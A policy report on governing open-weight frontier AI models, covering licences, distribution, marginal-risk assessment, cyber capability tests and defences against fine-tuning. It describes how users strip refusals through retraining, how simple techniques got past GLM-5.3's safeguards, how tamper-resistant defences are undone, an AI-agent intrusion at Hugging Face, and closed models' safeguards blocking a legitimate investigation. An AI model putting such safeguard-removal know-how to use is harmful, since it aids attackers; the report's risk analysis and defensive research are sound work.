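# Policy options for governing open-weight frontier AI models

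## What is an open-weight frontier model, and where can rules act on it?

An open-weight AI model is a model whose weights anyone can download, run and change. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and together they determine how it behaves. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Most companies at the very top keep their weights on their own servers and sell access through a website or an API, a connection through which other software sends requests. Others publish. The best open-weight model of early December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched a score that a closed model had first reached about three months earlier, by the count of Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

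Publishing an open-weight model permanently gives others a complete copy. A government that wants to influence what happens to the model must therefore act on the developer before the upload, or on the companies and users who handle copies afterwards.

### Weights, training and derivative models

A language model converts text into numbers, passes them through many layers of weights, and produces a probability for each possible next piece of text. The weights start out random. During training, the developer's computers compare the model's predictions with real text, shift each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeat this over trillions of words. Engineers measure the total arithmetic, called training compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP). Later rounds of training teach the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse some requests. The refusals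 depend on the same weights as the model's other behavior, so a person who has the weights can remove the refusals with further training.

The result is a set of very large files. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, of which about 104 billion are used in any one step, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Ergo, which Amazon published on 1 December 2026, has 1.1 trillion weights, and its smallest official version takes up 626 gigabytes, according to the German site KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026).

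Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data, at a small fraction of the original cost. One popular method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), reduces the cost by training far fewer values. If a layer's weights form a table W with d rows and k columns, LoRA leaves W unchanged and learns two thin tables, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns, whose product is added to W. This cuts the number of values to train from d × k to r × (d + k). With d and k both at 8,192 and r at 16, that means about 262,000 values instead of 67 million, or 0.4%. According to the explainer *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, adapting a general model this way takes a matter of hours on one high-end graphics chip. A model of Ergo's size needs a whole server just to hold the weights, so fine-tuning it costs more, though still a tiny fraction of the cost of the original training.

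A fine-tuned model is a derivative model. People also make derivative models by merging the weights of several models or by compressing a model, which means storing each weight less precisely. Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, does not require access to weights, so it also works on closed models.

### Open-weight and open-source

Many people call all these models open-source, which overstates what their developers have released. A developer can publish training data, code and weights separately. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, reserves the term "open-weight" for models whose weights the public can download, modify and fine-tune. It notes that users cannot reproduce the model from scratch without the data and the code.

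The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also has a definition for AI, which requires code and detailed information about the training data. In August 2026 Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, compared sixteen notable open releases with that definition and found that none supplied the required information about the data (*The State of Open Source AI*, 2026). Some research projects publish weights, data and code together. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of OLMo, a model family that Lambert helped to build at the research institute Ai2. It places Nvidia's Nemotron models partway to this level of openness because Nvidia releases much of their data but not all.

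The difference matters for what outsiders can learn. James Landay, a director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, argues in Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026) that researchers without the training data cannot study how it shaped a model's cultural assumptions or audit how fairly it represents different groups. Landay's phrase for a release of weights alone is "open distribution". For the control of misuse, though, the weights are the part that counts. They are what a person needs to run and repurpose a model, and missing training data is no obstacle to either. (EU law attaches consequences to a definition of its own.)

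### Why published weights are hard to govern

When something goes wrong with a closed model, the company that runs it can suspend a customer, tighten a filter or switch the model off, and governments can force it to do so. In 2026 the US Commerce Department used an export-control order to make Anthropic take two closed models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, fully offline, according to Stanford HAI. Nobody could carry out such an order for a model whose weights are already public.

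Nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model once people have downloaded them. A developer can delete the original download page, which makes the model harder to find and stops casual users, but copies on private disks and other websites remain. If the developer later finds a dangerous flaw, it can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone switch to it.

The developer also cannot monitor how an open-weight model is used. Requests to a closed model pass through the provider's servers, where staff and software can look for signs that someone is preparing an attack, but a model running on someone else's machine sends nothing back to the developer.

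Users can also remove a model's safeguards. Ergo's licence prohibits users from deliberately bypassing its protections, but a day after the release KIberblick found variants on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, whose makers had done so. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for something harmless, and standard evaluations often failed to flag the change. A closed provider also has separate programs that screen requests and answers. These programs are not part of the weights, and users who receive the programs as well can leave them switched off.

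The fourth difficulty, private use, depends on the hardware a model needs. Meta says in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that its 816-billion-weight model, Muse Spark Open, runs on two Apple desktop computers. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that the compressed version of Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, needs four Nvidia data-centre chips. Ergo needs at least four or eight such chips, depending on the type. A determined individual can therefore already run a strong model unseen, while the very largest models are mostly limited to organisations that own or rent servers. That limit comes from the price of hardware, so it is a weak basis for policy if compression and desktop machines keep improving.

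Many people want open weights for these same reasons. A company that runs its own copy keeps confidential data off other firms' servers, and no supplier can withdraw the model at short notice. Researchers can examine the calculations inside the model, which a closed service normally hides, and can retrain it to test an idea. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) describes tools for fine-tuning Muse Spark Open on examples and for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

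### Who publishes, and on what terms

Chinese companies dominated the field through the summer of 2026. In late September, Hedlin (2026) still wrote in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most capable open-weight models were Chinese. Several Western releases then arrived within weeks. Lambert (2026) writes in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that without Muse Spark Open, from Meta, and Beam, the first model from the American start-up Reflection, more than twenty Chinese open-weight models would have ranked above the best Western one. Meta held the title of strongest American open-weight model for less than seven weeks before Amazon (2026) claimed it for Ergo.

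| Publisher | Recent model | Weights public | Licence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI (China) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | Custom terms on the preceding Kimi K3: inference services above $20 million need a separate agreement | Raschka; Lambert |
| Z.ai, or Zhipu (China) | GLM-5.3 | 18 August 2026 | Custom: security review above $10 billion | Lambert; Lambert |
| DeepSeek (China) | V4.1-Flash | By September 2026 | MIT for DeepSeek's models | Hedlin; Lambert |
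| Alibaba (China) | Qwen3.8 | By September 2026 | Apache 2.0 for the Qwen family | Hedlin; Lambert |
| Mistral (France) | Large 4 | 29 October 2026 | Apache 2.0 on the models it offered in mid-2026 | Stanciuc; *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* |
| Meta (US) | Muse Spark Open | 15 October 2026 | Custom: separate agreement for inference services above $20 million, "Built with Muse" label, use policy | Meta; Lambert |
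| Amazon (US) | Ergo | 1 December 2026 | Custom: separate contract for hosts with $20 million in yearly revenue, use policy | KIberblick |
| Google (US) | Gemma 4 | By mid-2026 | Apache 2.0 | *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* |
| OpenAI (US) | gpt-oss | August 2025 | Apache 2.0 | Lambert |

Google and OpenAI belong on the list, although they keep their strongest models closed and their open models are well behind the leading Chinese ones in Lambert's count. Companies also change whether they release models openly. Meta launched the first Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026 and opened a later version in October. A regulator would also have to consider Beam, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and Inkling 2 Small, all of which are in Amazon's comparison of leading open-weight models.

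MIT and Apache 2.0 are standard software licences that let anyone use, modify, sell and pass on a model as long as they keep the notice attached, so a developer that chooses one gives up nearly all contractual control. In mid-2026 *What "Open-Weight AI" Means* described such licences as the default, with Meta's Llama the only exception among the major families. That description soon became outdated when Kimi K3, GLM-5.3, Muse Spark Open and Ergo came out under custom terms. Z.ai had used MIT for the version just before GLM-5.3. Google moved from custom terms to a standard licence. Its terms for early Gemma models reserved a right to restrict use remotely, but it released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0.

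### From the developer to the end user

Meta's release of Muse Spark Open shows how an open-weight model reaches users. Meta trained the model and offered its files on four model repositories, which are platforms that store models for others to download. These were Hugging Face and the model catalogues of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Seven inference hosts, including Together AI, Groq and Fireworks AI, offered the model the same day. Inference hosts run models on their own computers and sell access to customers, including businesses that build the models into products for end users. Anyone with the hardware can instead download the files from a repository and run the model privately.

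Until the weights are uploaded, the developer controls the training data, the safety training, the tests and the release date. Moonshot opened Kimi K3.1 Pro to paying customers on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). For those twelve days it ran a closed service that it could still have altered or withheld. Moonshot also says it cut hacking data before it released the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Mistral spent three weeks on further training between its preview and its upload, and Meta gave the open version of its model extra safety training. At this stage, a law can require tests, documentation, notice or a waiting period. This stage offers more control than any later one, and it ends the day the weights are published.

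After releasing the weights, the developer can control their use only through its licence, which does little to stop people willing to break it. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although Meta's terms prohibited this. Lambert adds that courts have yet to test many of these licences' terms.

The repository decides what it stores and who can download it. It can remove a file, label it, or ask users to identify themselves first. Lawmakers can require it to act on complaints. They can also make its hosting exemption, which frees a platform from liability for what users upload, conditional on due diligence checks of uploaders and files. The number of models makes this difficult. Hugging Face counts more than three million public models, according to the summary in AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*. Many people who make derivative models upload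 them to the same site, so a repository that removes one stripped version of Ergo may receive another the next day. Still, the repository is the only place where an outsider can see such versions appear.

An inference host is in much the same position as a closed provider. It knows who pays, it can read or filter requests, and it can cut a customer off, so rules on customer checks, record-keeping and refusal of service could all apply. The larger the model, the more users depend on a host. But a host that can monitor may choose not to. Amazon, for example, says that its hosting service, Bedrock, does not store customers' data. Developers already impose private rules on hosts through the $20 million clauses, which are more likely to work than a ban on misuse because they bind identifiable companies that have revenue and lawyers.

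A business that deploys an open-weight model chooses what to use it for. A bank that uses one to judge loan applications controls the instructions, the data and the degree of human review, whoever trained the model. The law on lending or discrimination applies to the bank as it would if it used any other software. Developers also push responsibility onto deployers. Amazon, for example, says it neither designed nor tested Ergo for uses that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants.

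One company can hold several of these positions at once. Amazon developed Ergo, runs it for customers on Bedrock and distributes Meta's weights, so a statute has to attach duties to activities rather than to types of company.

An end user who reaches the model through someone else's product controls little beyond the questions they ask, but one who runs a private copy controls the whole system. No host or deployer is there to notice how that copy is used. The remaining rules are the ordinary laws against fraud, hacking or making weapons, which the police can usually enforce only once there is an attempt or a victim to investigate.

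## How much risk does publishing weights add, and what is gained?

Publishing a model's weights lets people run private copies unseen. The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and other tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) sets out six steps for assessing this risk, adapted from computer security.

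### Six steps and a worked example

An analyst begins by specifying who would do what, and with which resources. "Cyberattacks" is too broad a category, because writing malware and searching software for flaws are different activities that face different defences. Kapoor and colleagues analysed the automated search for flaws, with lone hackers, small groups and states as the possible attackers.

Next the analyst describes the existing risk, which is what those attackers can do without an open-weight model. This risk was already considerable. Attackers have long used fuzzers, programs that feed software odd inputs until something breaks, and free toolkits such as Metasploit. Defenders have to deal with every flaw because an attacker needs only one that works. The analyst also lists the existing defences. Companies layer their protections so that a single flaw does not expose everything, run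 the same tools on their own code, and pay outsiders who report flaws.

The analyst then looks for evidence that open weights add to the risk. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case of malicious users automating the search for security flaws with an open model. They also doubted that closed services offered much protection. Legitimate security testers search for flaws too, so a provider that monitors its customers may still fail to tell criminals from testers.

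The fifth step is to estimate how easily defenders could adapt. Researchers had already used language models to extend a popular fuzzing tool, and Google was using them to explain suspicious files in its malware scanner. The final step is to state the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best search tools and would invest in using them, and that stronger models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Under those assumptions, they judged the marginal risk low.

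The same procedure led to the opposite conclusion for fake sexual images of real people. Editing software had long made such images possible, but open image models let people without any skill produce them in large numbers, and users could fine-tune a model on images of a particular victim. Some of these models run on a phone, so nobody can withdraw them from use.

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven published studies of misuse against their six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They said that none of those six was enough on its own to establish an added risk, though they did not call the studies wrong. They also acknowledge that their method offers no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits of a release or the downsides of withholding a model, and that it covers only dangers someone has already thought of.

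### When small increments add up

Comparing each new open model only with its predecessor can hide a large cumulative increase in risk. Suppose each release raises the number of successful attacks of some kind by 5% over the level its predecessor made possible. Each increase looks minor, but after ten releases the number is about 1.63 times (1.05¹⁰) where it started. The comparison also favors companies that publish after a careless rival, since they can point to the rival's release and call their own harmless.

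An analyst can partly address this by measuring every release against a fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2023, and reporting that figure next to the increment. Kapoor and colleagues allow other baselines, including hypothetical ones such as offering the same model only through an API.

Supporters of open release reply that a decision about a model should still depend on the risk that model adds. Blocking the eleventh model does not withdraw the first ten, so it prevents only the harm that the eleventh would have added. A Lawfare article on restricting powerful hacking models makes a similar point, describing freely available models as already very useful for organising attacks. This argument is sound for a single decision, but it is weaker for a standing rule, which would apply to the whole series of models, and it does not help when one release greatly increases the risk.

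Defences also accumulate. If companies repair their systems faster than models improve, ten small gains in capability may not increase the number of successful attacks. Whether companies do so depends heavily on how much time they get. If lawmakers made marginal risk a trigger for legal duties, the baseline used to measure it would directly affect when those duties apply.

### How far open models trail closed ones

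Defenders who can use the best closed models have a head start until an open model catches up. Testers usually measure this head start by finding which closed model a new open model matches in test scores, then counting the months between the two releases.

The most detailed public estimate for hacking skills comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The estimate is based on two kinds of test. In the narrow one, models had five tries at each of 70 tasks, which ranged from problems for a technically minded novice to problems for an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June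 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February.

The other test is a cyber range, a simulated network that the model must attack on its own from start to finish. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer ranges than tasks. A model may also stall because it cannot plan over a long period rather than because it lacks hacking knowledge.

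AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department, combines many tests into one rating. Its statistical method, item response theory, estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability from which models solved which tasks. Much as in chess ratings, a lead of D points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by 10^(D/400). If one model solves a task half the time, a model rated 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1, so it succeeds about 91% of the time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model close to Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks, which agrees with the results on AISI's narrow tasks, but close to an older model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, overall. CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged by about eight months overall.

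| Open-weight model | Tester | What it measured | Closest closed model | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Cyber ranges | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Combined cyber rating | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Combined overall rating | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
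| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Overall capability | The frontier in general | 8 months |

Other estimates fall in or near this range. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives four to eight months for AI in general, based on outside data, and Raschka's December figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 91% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 96%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Strong models now score near the maximum on the public test, so it no longer separates them well, and developers may have trained on public questions, deliberately or not. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on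 coding, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a software test of its own.

Scores also depend on the test procedure, even when the tasks are identical. ExploitBench gives models 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs and measures how far each model gets towards a working attack. GLM-5.2 scored 21% in CAISI's report of 8 July and 24% in a later joint test by CAISI and AISI. Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, describes a procedure that credits a task with everything the model achieved across three revisions, so Z.ai's scores are not directly comparable with CAISI's.

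A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21% on ExploitBench and Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 57%, although Mythos Preview was only about two months older. Closed models had improved sharply in April 2026, so an open model could match the best model from February and still be far below the current best. AISI warned that its estimate was not a prediction of when open models would make the same gain.

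The official figures may overstate how far open models lag behind closed ones in usefulness to an attacker. CAISI measured the closed models' capabilities with their filters switched off, but an attacker from the general public would normally have to choose between a filtered closed model and an unfiltered open one. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models.

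Open models improved quickly over the summer. In late July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed Moonshot's Kimi K3 above GLM-5.2 and well below the leading closed models. On The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, it never achieved the most serious result, running arbitrary code on the target, whereas the best closed models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws. The simulated network has no staff or software defending it, so the one full completion means that Kimi K3 can attack a small, poorly defended network once someone has given it access.

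### Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and the South Korean breaches

Test scores don't measure actual harm. In a November 2026 joint report on Chinese open-weight models, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party cited two recent events as signs that the danger was no longer theoretical.

The first event was the release of GLM-5.3 by Zhipu (Z.ai). The committees cite a finding by an American developer, Anthropic, that the model could build complete attacks on software at a level comparable to Anthropic's own Mythos Preview, which the company had kept from general release. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 is strong at building such attacks without human help. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Anthropic's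 protected Claude models.

Anthropic competes with Zhipu and had an interest in this comparison. But CAISI had published its own assessment twelve days earlier, and according to the House committees, it ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. That ranking supports the claim that the model is unusually strong, but because it is only among open models, it does not by itself establish that GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview.

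Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. As with other open-weight models, users who run a private copy can remove these protections, which the House committees estimate costs a few thousand dollars of computing.

The breaches in South Korea, which came to light on 30 September, did cause harm. *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026) reports that by mid-October the financial regulator had counted 16 affected firms and about 100,000 exposed personal records. The House Homeland Security Committee relies on public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Those details trace back to *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (CrowdStrike, 2026), which describes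 servers that the American security firm linked to the campaign.

CrowdStrike found records of the attacker's AI sessions on those servers. The tool, ARTEX, automates penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and ran mainly on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* that the attacker also used GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 in separate sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can run on other companies' models.

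AI clearly helped this fairly unskilled attacker. When Moon (2026, *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*) asked CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers what the technology had enabled the attacker to do, Meyers answered, "All of it," but he put equal stress on the victims' poor security. The attacker got in through side systems for employees and loan brokers, partly with SQL injection, an old technique that enters database commands into a website's input fields. Regulators found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 financial firms they reviewed.

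It is much less certain that the breaches depended on open weights. CrowdStrike thought the attacker had probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller of API access, according to Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026). If so, the attacker did not need a private copy of the model. The reseller may have run its own copy, which open weights make possible, or it may have passed requests on to DeepSeek's service. In the second case, the same attack could have happened even if DeepSeek had never published the weights. The breaches are good evidence that AI lets weak attackers do more, but we can learn little from them about how much risk publishing weights adds.

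For biological weapons, the evidence is older or indirect. Kapoor and colleagues cited two 2024 studies in which language models gave no significant advantage over the internet in finding the necessary information. Those studies are a weak guide to current models, which are far more capable and, according to AISI, outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models did, but it did not check whether the answers were correct, so its test does not show whether the model gives an advantage over the internet.

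### Research, prices, privacy and defence

Published weights let researchers look inside a model and, because the weights stay available, repeat earlier experiments on it. Kapoor and colleagues note that closed developers regularly retire old models, after which nobody can rerun the studies that used them. AISI depends on open weights for part of its safety research.

Publishing weights also lets foreign governments, universities and critics test a model even if its developer would prefer they didn't. CAISI, for example, downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on government-controlled servers, without going through Z.ai. To measure a closed model's full abilities, by contrast, testers need the developer to switch off its filters.

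Open-weight models can be much cheaper to use than closed ones. At list prices, a long run on AISI's cyber range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12. Attackers and legitimate businesses both benefit from these savings.

Openness explains only part of the low prices. Any inference host can offer the same open model, which puts pressure on margins. But the House Homeland Security Committee points to state investment and subsidised computing that support loss-making Chinese developers, and warns that customers who adopt a cheap model may find it expensive to leave. Customers can keep running a version they have downloaded, which limits that danger, but the next version may not be open. Kapoor and colleagues expect open models to increase competition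 among companies that build on them, but doubt that they will do much about concentration in chips and computing.

Only organisations with the hardware to run an open-weight model themselves gain privacy from doing so. A customer who rents the model from an inference host shares data with the host, much as a customer of a closed service shares data with its provider.

When attackers broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company needed both privacy and a model that would not refuse. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack that an AI agent system ran from beginning to end. A malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes uploads, and the agents then collected passwords and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend.

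Staff wanted to use AI to reconstruct what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading models through commercial APIs, but the log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own servers and finished in hours what they say would usually take days. The stolen passwords in the log never left the company's systems.

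Hugging Face makes money from open models, and this is a single case, but its account is specific and not overstated. The company says that the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and that it did not know whether the attacker had used an open or a closed model. The two advantages it found differ in how much they depend on open weights. A closed provider could solve the refusals by giving verified investigators a less restricted service, but it would be harder to solve the problem of investigators sending live passwords to another company.

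The permissiveness that helped Hugging Face also worries the testers. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused to help build an attack in ten practical tasks whose wording didn't reveal a bad purpose. A developer cannot easily train a model to help investigators with attack code but refuse criminals the same help.

Closed models also help defenders, without giving attackers the same access. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Z.ai objected that this leaves out small security teams and volunteers who maintain open-source software, and presented GLM-5.3 as a tool for them. The defenders' head start was also short. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and anyone could download GLM-5.3 by 18 August.

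## Can a developer show before release that its weights are safe to publish?

Developers often report how reliably a new model refuses harmful requests. For an open-weight model, that figure applies only to the version the developer uploads. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists nine leading models that score between 98% and 99.8% on StrongREJECT, a safety test made up of harmful requests. Six of them are open-weight, and anyone can retrain those six until they stop refusing, so their scores are weak evidence of what people could do with them.

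A developer that plans to publish weights has to assess the most dangerous version a capable adversary could make from them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to do this by attacking its own model, gpt-oss, before release. The paper covers adversaries who only train away the model's refusals and adversaries who also train it in a dangerous field. Fine-tuning a model for ordinary science or security work can also add dangerous skills, even if no one intends harm.

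### OpenAI's attack on its own model

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) considers whether an adversary could fine-tune the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry, or in hacking, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. "High" is a level in OpenAI's safety framework. A model reaches it in biology if it gives novices meaningful new help towards creating a known biological threat.

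Wallace and colleagues imagined an adversary who had technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They played this role using OpenAI's in-house training tools. Their training cut refusals to nearly zero with little effect on general ability. They then trained one version in biology, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking puzzles.

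They compared the results with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High. For biology they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to approximate what an attacker might get by tricking the closed service.

The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one biology test and did worse on the company's other biology tests. It answered written questions well but could not match human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. In tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. It was generally the strongest open model, but on most of the tests, at least one existing open model already scored at or near the level of the released version of gpt-oss.

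Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival open models or give them the same tools, so they underestimated how dangerous those models could become. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, which strengthens the case that its release added little risk.

The extra training barely improved the model's hacking, raising scores on professional-level puzzles by less than the margin of error. On five simulated networks, every model, including o3, scored zero unless it received hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time, mishandling tools and giving up too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching a private copy of some software for flaws, but doing so on a live system would risk detection.

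OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field. The results contributed to the decision to publish.

Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI measured gpt-oss against a changing standard, under its own framework and without external oversight. SecureBio's involvement only partly answers this objection, because OpenAI still set the threshold and made the release decision.

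Models have certainly advanced since the zero scores of 2025, which were a finding about the models of that summer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the company's July family as High in both biology and hacking. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's open-weight model matched a closed Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest one. Wallace and colleagues had themselves warned that small increments could add up, and had said that developers should weigh absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

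### Testing since gpt-oss

Developers have not settled on a common practice for evaluating open-weight models before release. According to Petropoulos and colleagues, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable evaluations. Özcan and colleagues found that one company could freely publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly.

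Thinking Machines, an American start-up, followed OpenAI's approach more closely before it published Inkling, a model with 975 billion weights, in July 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes internal tests, early access for four outside organisations and a fine-tuning study. FAR.AI tested for dangerous knowledge and hacking, Apollo Research for deception and sabotage, Scale AI for general misuse, and Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users. In the fine-tuning study, the company trained versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests and found them comparable to existing open models in the dangerous fields.

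That study covers an adversary who removes the model's refusals. The company does not describe any further training to make Inkling better at biology or hacking, which was the more demanding half of OpenAI's test. It published its conclusion without the altered versions' scores. Besides comparing Inkling with other models, the company examined whether the model's handling of images and audio, or the ease of customising it, would make existing dangerous abilities easier to use.

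### Safeguards meant to survive retraining

A worst-case test can show that a model is safe to publish if the model stays weak even after retraining. A developer with a stronger model would need safeguards that an adversary cannot easily undo.

Tamper-resistant training changes a finished model so that later fine-tuning restores less of a dangerous ability, for example by simulating attacks and training against them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers could consistently undo the existing methods within several hundred fine-tuning steps (updates of the weights). *TamperBench* (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering and found the defences largely unsuccessful. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) describes ways to attack two prominent defences without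 any fine-tuning. These attacks succeeded between 16% and 96% of the time, depending on the model and the test, because the harmful knowledge was still in the weights.

Developers can try to keep that knowledge out from the start by filtering the training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, changing only the data. A quick filter flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list related to dangerous biology. The strictest version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the data for the final phase of training and restored those it judged harmless.

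The filtered models did much worse on questions about biology relevant to weapons and no worse on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens (pieces of text) from relevant scientific papers. The models still resisted relearning this knowledge, after more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the older defences could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, which quickly defeated one of those defences, did not restore the knowledge either.

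Filtering fails, however, when someone supplies the missing knowledge at run time. The filtered models answered well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer, and a model with a search tool could find such passages itself. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search tool directly, so the model may add little. That is a fair reply when the person needs a single fact, but it is weaker when the model can read and combine hundreds of papers. Adding circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts a model's processing of harmful material, stopped the filtered models from using the passages, but no defence in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages.

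Ten thousand steps also cost an attacker little money. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the computing cost of one such attack at about $50, assuming the attacker already has suitable text. The paper's own experiment removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored almost all the lost performance, at a cost of $47 to $79 for the largest model, which has 3 billion weights.

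Restoring the 3-billion-weight model took roughly three to six times as much computing as restoring one with 650 million weights. If the computing needed kept rising in proportion to size, restoring a model with a trillion weights would cost very roughly $16,000 to $26,000. Nobody has tested this at that scale, and language models may behave differently.

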